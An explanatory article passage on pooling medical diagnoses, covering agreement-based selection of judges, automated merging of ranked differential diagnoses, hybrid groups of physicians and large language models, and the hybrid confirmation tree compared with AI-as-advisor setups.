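The team tested the method on data with known answers. Among 101 radiologists reading 155 mammograms, the correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.56. It was 0.83 among 40 dermatologists judging 108 skin lesions, 0.84 among 90 people forecasting political and economic events, and also 0.84 among 99 people guessing which of two cities was larger. About 20 to 30 decisions per person were enough to pick out the better judges. Groups of three whose members often agreed also made better majority decisions than groups whose members agreed less, mainly because their members were more accurate. This explains the apparent conflict with the common advice to seek diversity.

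The method can fail when errors are correlated within part of the group. For example, five of nine doctors might have learned the same flawed routine and always give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time, while the other four judge independently and are each right 80% of the time. Each of the five would agree with colleagues 78% of the time on average, and each of the other four only about 61%, so the method would select the less accurate doctors. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found no sign of it in their four datasets.

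They also found another limit, which is that people who agreed most with others were not more accurate on "wicked" cases, their term for cases that most people got wrong. The method finds people who are good overall, but they are not necessarily the ones who will spot what everybody else has missed.

### From yes or no to open-ended diagnosis

All these rules work only with answers that a computer can count. But outside screening, a doctor usually starts with a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Two doctors may describe the same condition in different words.

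Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues had pooled such lists in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (2019), using the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practise on real patient cases. Groups of nonspecialists did better than individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field. According to the medical magazine The Hospitalist, groups of nine reached 85.6% accuracy, against 62.5% for individuals. But people had to decide by hand which answers matched the correct diagnosis. This was slow, and it gave the correct diagnosis an unfair advantage because they merged its synonyms but not those of wrong diagnoses. It also cannot work for a new patient, whose correct diagnosis nobody knows yet.

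In *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* (2023), Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues automated the matching. Herzog was again a co-author, with researchers in Rome and Norway. Their program first standardizes each answer, for instance by converting British spelling to American and plurals to singulars. It then looks for an exact match in SNOMED CT, an international catalogue of medical terms that gives each concept a number and a list of synonyms. "OSA" and "obstructive sleep apnea" share a number, while "sleep apnea" has a different one.

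Next, the program gives each diagnosis a score of 1 divided by its rank on the doctor's list, so a first choice scores 1, a second 1/2 and a third 1/3. It then adds up the scores for each concept and sorts the concepts into one collective list. In the paper's example, one user ranked obstructive sleep apnea second and another ranked it first, so it scored 1/2 + 1 = 1.5 and came top. Counting every listed diagnosis equally worked less well, because people's first choices were much more likely to be right than their later ones.

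The team started from 1,572 cases on the platform and kept the 1,333 whose correct diagnosis had an exact match. For each case, they sampled ten of the people who had solved it, ranging from medical students to senior physicians. The correct diagnosis was among the top three for 46% of individuals and 76% of groups of ten. Groups' longer lists could explain part of that increase, since a user could enter just one diagnosis while a group will usually produce several. They cannot explain all of it, because groups also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often.

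The program discarded the 13% of users' answers that had no exact match, and it counted diagnoses that were slightly too broad or too narrow as wrong. This strict matching probably explains some of the gap between these figures and the higher ones from Barnett's team. When Kurvers and colleagues also accepted concepts directly above or below the correct one in the catalogue, accuracy rose substantially for groups of every size.

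"Hybrid" in the paper's title refers to the combination of people and knowledge engineering, which organises expert knowledge so that software can use it. People made all the diagnoses, and Kurvers and his colleagues added large language models to the pool only in later work.

The study's main stated limitation is its selection of cases. An expert panel chose them, and the platform could remove those that many users reported as unclear or poor, so the collection may contain too few very difficult or rare ones. Pooling might help less with those, because a group cannot outvote a mistake that most of its members make. There is some evidence of this in general practice. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (2024), Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, again including Kurvers, found that pooling family doctors' diagnoses helped on average but not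 for every patient case.

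## Combining human judgment with AI

The program that Kurvers and his colleagues published in 2023 merges ranked lists of diagnoses. In a later study, the team combined doctors' lists with lists from large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that answer questions in ordinary language. Together, the doctors and LLMs formed a hybrid collective, a group that pools judgments from humans and AI systems.

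### HACID and the first hybrid groups

The study was part of HACID, an EU-funded project that Vito Trianni coordinated at the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies in Rome (ISTC-CNR). Trianni also co-wrote the 2023 paper. ISTC-CNR lists Kurvers and Stefan Herzog as the principal investigators in Berlin and dates the project from September 2022 to August 2025. *Hybrid Human Artificial Collective Intelligence in Open-Ended Decision Making*, the project's entry in the EU research database CORDIS, gives February 2026 as the end date and €1.88 million as the EU's contribution.

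HACID covered medical diagnosis and adaptation to climate change. According to CORDIS's *Hybrid collective intelligence for decision support in medical diagnostics and climate services*, the original plan was for experts to select the evidence relevant to a case and propose solutions. Software would then merge their proposals using a knowledge graph (a map of a field's concepts and the links between them) and add its own suggestions. Trianni notes in CORDIS's *Hybrid collective intelligence* that ChatGPT did not exist when the project started. By 2024, LLMs could write a whole differential diagnosis.

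In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding such models to a group of doctors. Nikolas Zöller and Julian Berger both worked at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, and their co-authors included Kurvers, Herzog and Trianni. The team used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, for which physicians, from trainees to senior doctors, had given 40,762 differential diagnoses. They gave the same cases to five LLMs and asked each for its five most probable diagnoses.

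The team pooled diagnoses much as in 2023, matching each one to a medical catalogue and scoring it as 1 divided by its rank. This time, they also multiplied each score by a weight based on the accuracy of its source. Each LLM had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many of them had solved only a few cases. The team set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest.

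Four of the five LLMs were more accurate than the average physician, and all five together beat 85% of physicians on the cases those physicians had solved. But adding one physician improved the results of every LLM. Adding an LLM also helped groups of physicians, and adding one of the two best LLMs helped them more than adding another physician.

A less accurate physician can help because the physician's and LLM's scores are added together. Suppose an LLM ranks a wrong diagnosis first and the right one third, while a physician, with 0.8 times the LLM's weight, ranks the right one first. The right diagnosis scores 1/3 + 0.8 = 1.13, beating the LLM's first choice, which scores 1. If the LLM is right and the physician is wrong, the LLM's first choice still wins by 1 to 0.8, unless the physician's wrong answer is also on the LLM's list. Wrong answers can vary widely because the catalogue contains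 more than 83,000 disorders.

Combining physicians with LLMs works only if the two fail on different cases. The correct diagnosis was missing from an LLM's list in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, a single physician named it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five physicians 55% to 65% of the time. Physicians named the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, so the cases that LLMs missed were harder for physicians too, but many of the failures did not overlap. For the LLM with the fewest misses, a physician supplied the missing diagnosis in about 10% of all cases (30% of 34%). LLMs agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong, so a physician may be a better source of new answers than another LLM of similar accuracy.

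Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper bound on what clinics could expect, because the platform's selection may have left out many routine cases. The cases also contained no images, and nobody treated a patient on the basis of a pooled diagnosis.

In *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, the Max Planck Society's press release for the study, Herzog calls AI a complementary tool and says the aim is not to replace people. The release also quotes Zöller and Trianni, but not Kurvers. Kurvers's comment about the "life-saving potential" of collective intelligence, in the Max Planck Society's *Collective intelligence makes fewer diagnostic errors*, was about the 2023 study, not LLMs.

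The LLMs in the 2025 study, which included GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, date from 2023 and early 2024. Adding a physician helped the best of them least, so the benefit may well shrink as models improve. If a newer model missed only 10% of diagnoses and a physician still got 30% of those right, the physician could correct 3 cases in 100 instead of 10. The cases the model still missed would probably be harder for physicians too, and a physician's wrong answer could sometimes displace a correct one.

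### Why combinations often trail the better partner

Zöller and colleagues had found complementarity, meaning that humans and AI together were more accurate than either alone. Most experiments do not find it. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' *g*, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Humans with AI did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than humans or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

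Combinations of humans and AI beat both humans alone and AI alone when the humans were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one study that used the same design for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but people with the AI's help were right only 69% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

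In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, an arrangement Kurvers and his co-authors call AI-as-advisor. The meta-analysis therefore mainly measures how well people use advice. It provides much weaker evidence about pooling separate judgments by people and AI, as Zöller's team did.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, including LLMs. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find and read the studies, and checked samples of the agents' work themselves. Across 420 papers, people again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53). In the much smaller set of results that included the AI working alone, people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35).

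That is a reason to doubt that newer models make complementarity easier to achieve, but the average covers many kinds of task and isn't specific to physicians. *Clinician-AI collaboration*, the announcement of a July 2026 seminar, describes a study in which an AI system improved physicians' diagnoses. Whether physicians improve the AI's diagnoses is a separate question, still open for the models of late 2026. Repeating Zöller's analysis with current models and new cases would test this directly.

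### The hybrid confirmation tree

Zöller's method needs past cases with known answers to set its weights. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler rule for yes-or-no decisions. Kurvers, the senior author, and some of the same colleagues presented an early version at a conference in 2023.

In a hybrid confirmation tree, one human and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second human breaks the tie. This amounts to a majority vote among two people and an AI, but the second person is needed only when the first two votes differ.

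If each human is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and all their errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is:

*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The first term covers cases in which the first human and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong and the second human sides with the first. In the third, the first human is wrong and the second sides with the AI. If each human is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the total is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 82.6%. The tree is then more accurate than the AI, either human, or a majority of three such humans (78.4%).

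The first human and the AI disagree in 38% of cases, so a decision takes 1.38 human judgments on average. A majority vote among three people takes 2.42, even if the third person votes only when the first two disagree.

A sufficiently accurate AI would do better alone than as part of the tree, because two less accurate humans can overrule it, just as two average doctors can outvote a much better one. If the humans are each right 70% of the time, this happens when the AI's accuracy is above about 84.5%, the same limit as for the doctors.

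Correlated errors narrow the range further. If the two humans always gave the same answer, the second would always side with the first, and the tree would be right 70% of the time, however good the AI was. Berger and colleagues varied these correlations in a model and found that the tree works best when humans and AI are about equally accurate and their errors do not overlap much.

They then applied the rule to six existing datasets: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasting, one on deepfake videos and one on whether offenders would be arrested again. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with those of every possible pair of people who had judged the case. The rule was more accurate than a three-person majority on all six datasets, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It also beat majorities of 15 people.

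But the tree was less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets, even for rearrests, where the AI was only slightly better than people. This matches the model's predictions once the researchers entered the correlations they had measured. So the tree did not achieve complementarity in any of them, though it had done so easily in the 82.6% example.

Berger and colleagues reply that accuracy is not the only consideration. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-stakes uses, and people want someone to be accountable for a decision. The tree gives only final answers that at least one human has reached independently. If an organisation cannot let the AI decide alone, the tree is best compared with other ways of keeping people involved.

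The tree also lets an organisation choose which errors to avoid, much as a quorum rule does. Many AI systems give a probability, and the organisation must decide how high it has to be to count as a yes. If the threshold is so low that the AI's output always counts as a yes, the group's answer is yes whenever at least one human says yes. If it is so high that the output never does, both humans have to say yes. Thresholds in between strike a balance between missed cases and false alarms. A cancer clinic might choose a low threshold to miss fewer cancers, while an investor might choose a high one to avoid bad purchases.

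### Tiebreakers and advice-takers

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), written by much the same team, compared the tree with AI-as-advisor, the arrangement behind most of the disappointing results in the meta-analysis. It used ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Four came from medicine (two on skin cancer and two on growths seen during colonoscopies), and the others covered deepfakes, news headlines, rearrests and three kinds of online review. Each dataset included judgments people had made without AI, which the researchers fed into simulated trees, and judgments people had made with AI advice.

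The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). That figure depends heavily on the rearrest data, which supplied more than half of the cases and showed a gain of 5.8 points. The unweighted average gain across the ten datasets was about 3.4 points, and gains in the four medical datasets ranged from 1.1 to 4.7 points.

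The difference arose in the cases, about a third of the total, where a person's own judgment conflicted with the AI's. When the AI was right, people who received its advice changed their minds 34% of the time, while tiebreakers, who judged the case without knowing the AI's answer, sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, advised people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while tiebreakers rejected the AI's error 47% of the time. Cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, so an independent second opinion offers little protection in those cases.

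The tree was more accurate on average because the AI was right in most of these conflicts. The AI gave a correct opposing answer in 21% of all cases and an incorrect one in 13%. The tree gained about 8 points from the first group (21% × 37 points) and lost about 4 from the second (13% × 33 points). An organisation that cares mostly about catching the AI's mistakes might still prefer advised humans, although their average accuracy is lower.

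Stubbornness about advice also helps explain the meta-analysis. In the earlier example, humans are right 70% of the time and an AI is right 80%. If people adopt 34% of the AI's correct opposing answers and 20% of its incorrect ones, they will be right 75.4% of the time. That is better than they would do alone, but worse than the 80% they would get by always accepting the AI's answer.

Berger and colleagues used signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse how people tell signal from noise, to separate two possible causes: a poor ability to distinguish good advice from bad, and a general reluctance to take advice. They found both, in proportions that varied between datasets. Using these two quantities and the accuracy of the humans and the AI, their model correctly predicted whether the tree or the advised humans would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons.

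According to the model, AI advice should work better than the tree, in which a second person breaks ties, when the AI is much more accurate than people and they accept nearly everything it recommends. With the hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, and the AI was right 87% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers did 6.6 points worse than the tree. When the researchers also told them how accurate the AI was, they did about 6 points better than the tree, without needing a second judge.

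Explanations of the AI's reasoning helped less reliably. The researchers compared the tree with 16 conditions in which people received explanations or similar extra information. The tree was more accurate in 11, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three, all three from the hotel reviews. Dermatologists who saw an explanation did no better than those who saw only the AI's diagnosis.

The tree's main drawback is that it needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. The advised humans worked without a second person, so part of the tree's lead may come from the extra human judgment. Comparing the tree with two advised humans, or with one advised human and an independent colleague, would show how much. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the best experts for ties, because a strong tiebreaker improved results much more than a weak one harmed them. A senior doctor would then see only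 the cases on which a junior colleague and the AI disagreed.

They also argue that judging before seeing any AI output may protect people's skills, which could fade with a habit of following recommendations. That is plausible, but the ten datasets contain no long-term measurements that could confirm it.

### LLMs and the independence of groups

Pooling and the confirmation tree both rely on people forming their own judgments first, and widespread use of LLMs could make that less common. Burton and Lopez-Lopez (2024) examine such effects in *How large language models can reshape collective intelligence*, with 26 co-authors including Kurvers, Berger, Herzog and Hertwig. According to the Max Planck Society's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*, LLMs can bring more people into a discussion by helping with translation and writing, speed up the search for ideas, summarise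 opinions and help groups find common ground. But people who get answers from an LLM may stop contributing to shared sources such as Wikipedia. LLMs may also leave out minority views, which could lead people to believe there is more agreement than there is. The researchers want developers to disclose where their training data come from and to accept outside audits.

False agreement is also a danger when doctors' diagnoses are pooled. If five doctors consult the same LLM before writing down their diagnoses, they may all repeat its mistake, and their combined list will seem to contain five independent opinions when it is closer to one. A hospital that wants the benefit Zöller and colleagues measured would have to collect the doctors' answers before showing them the LLM's.
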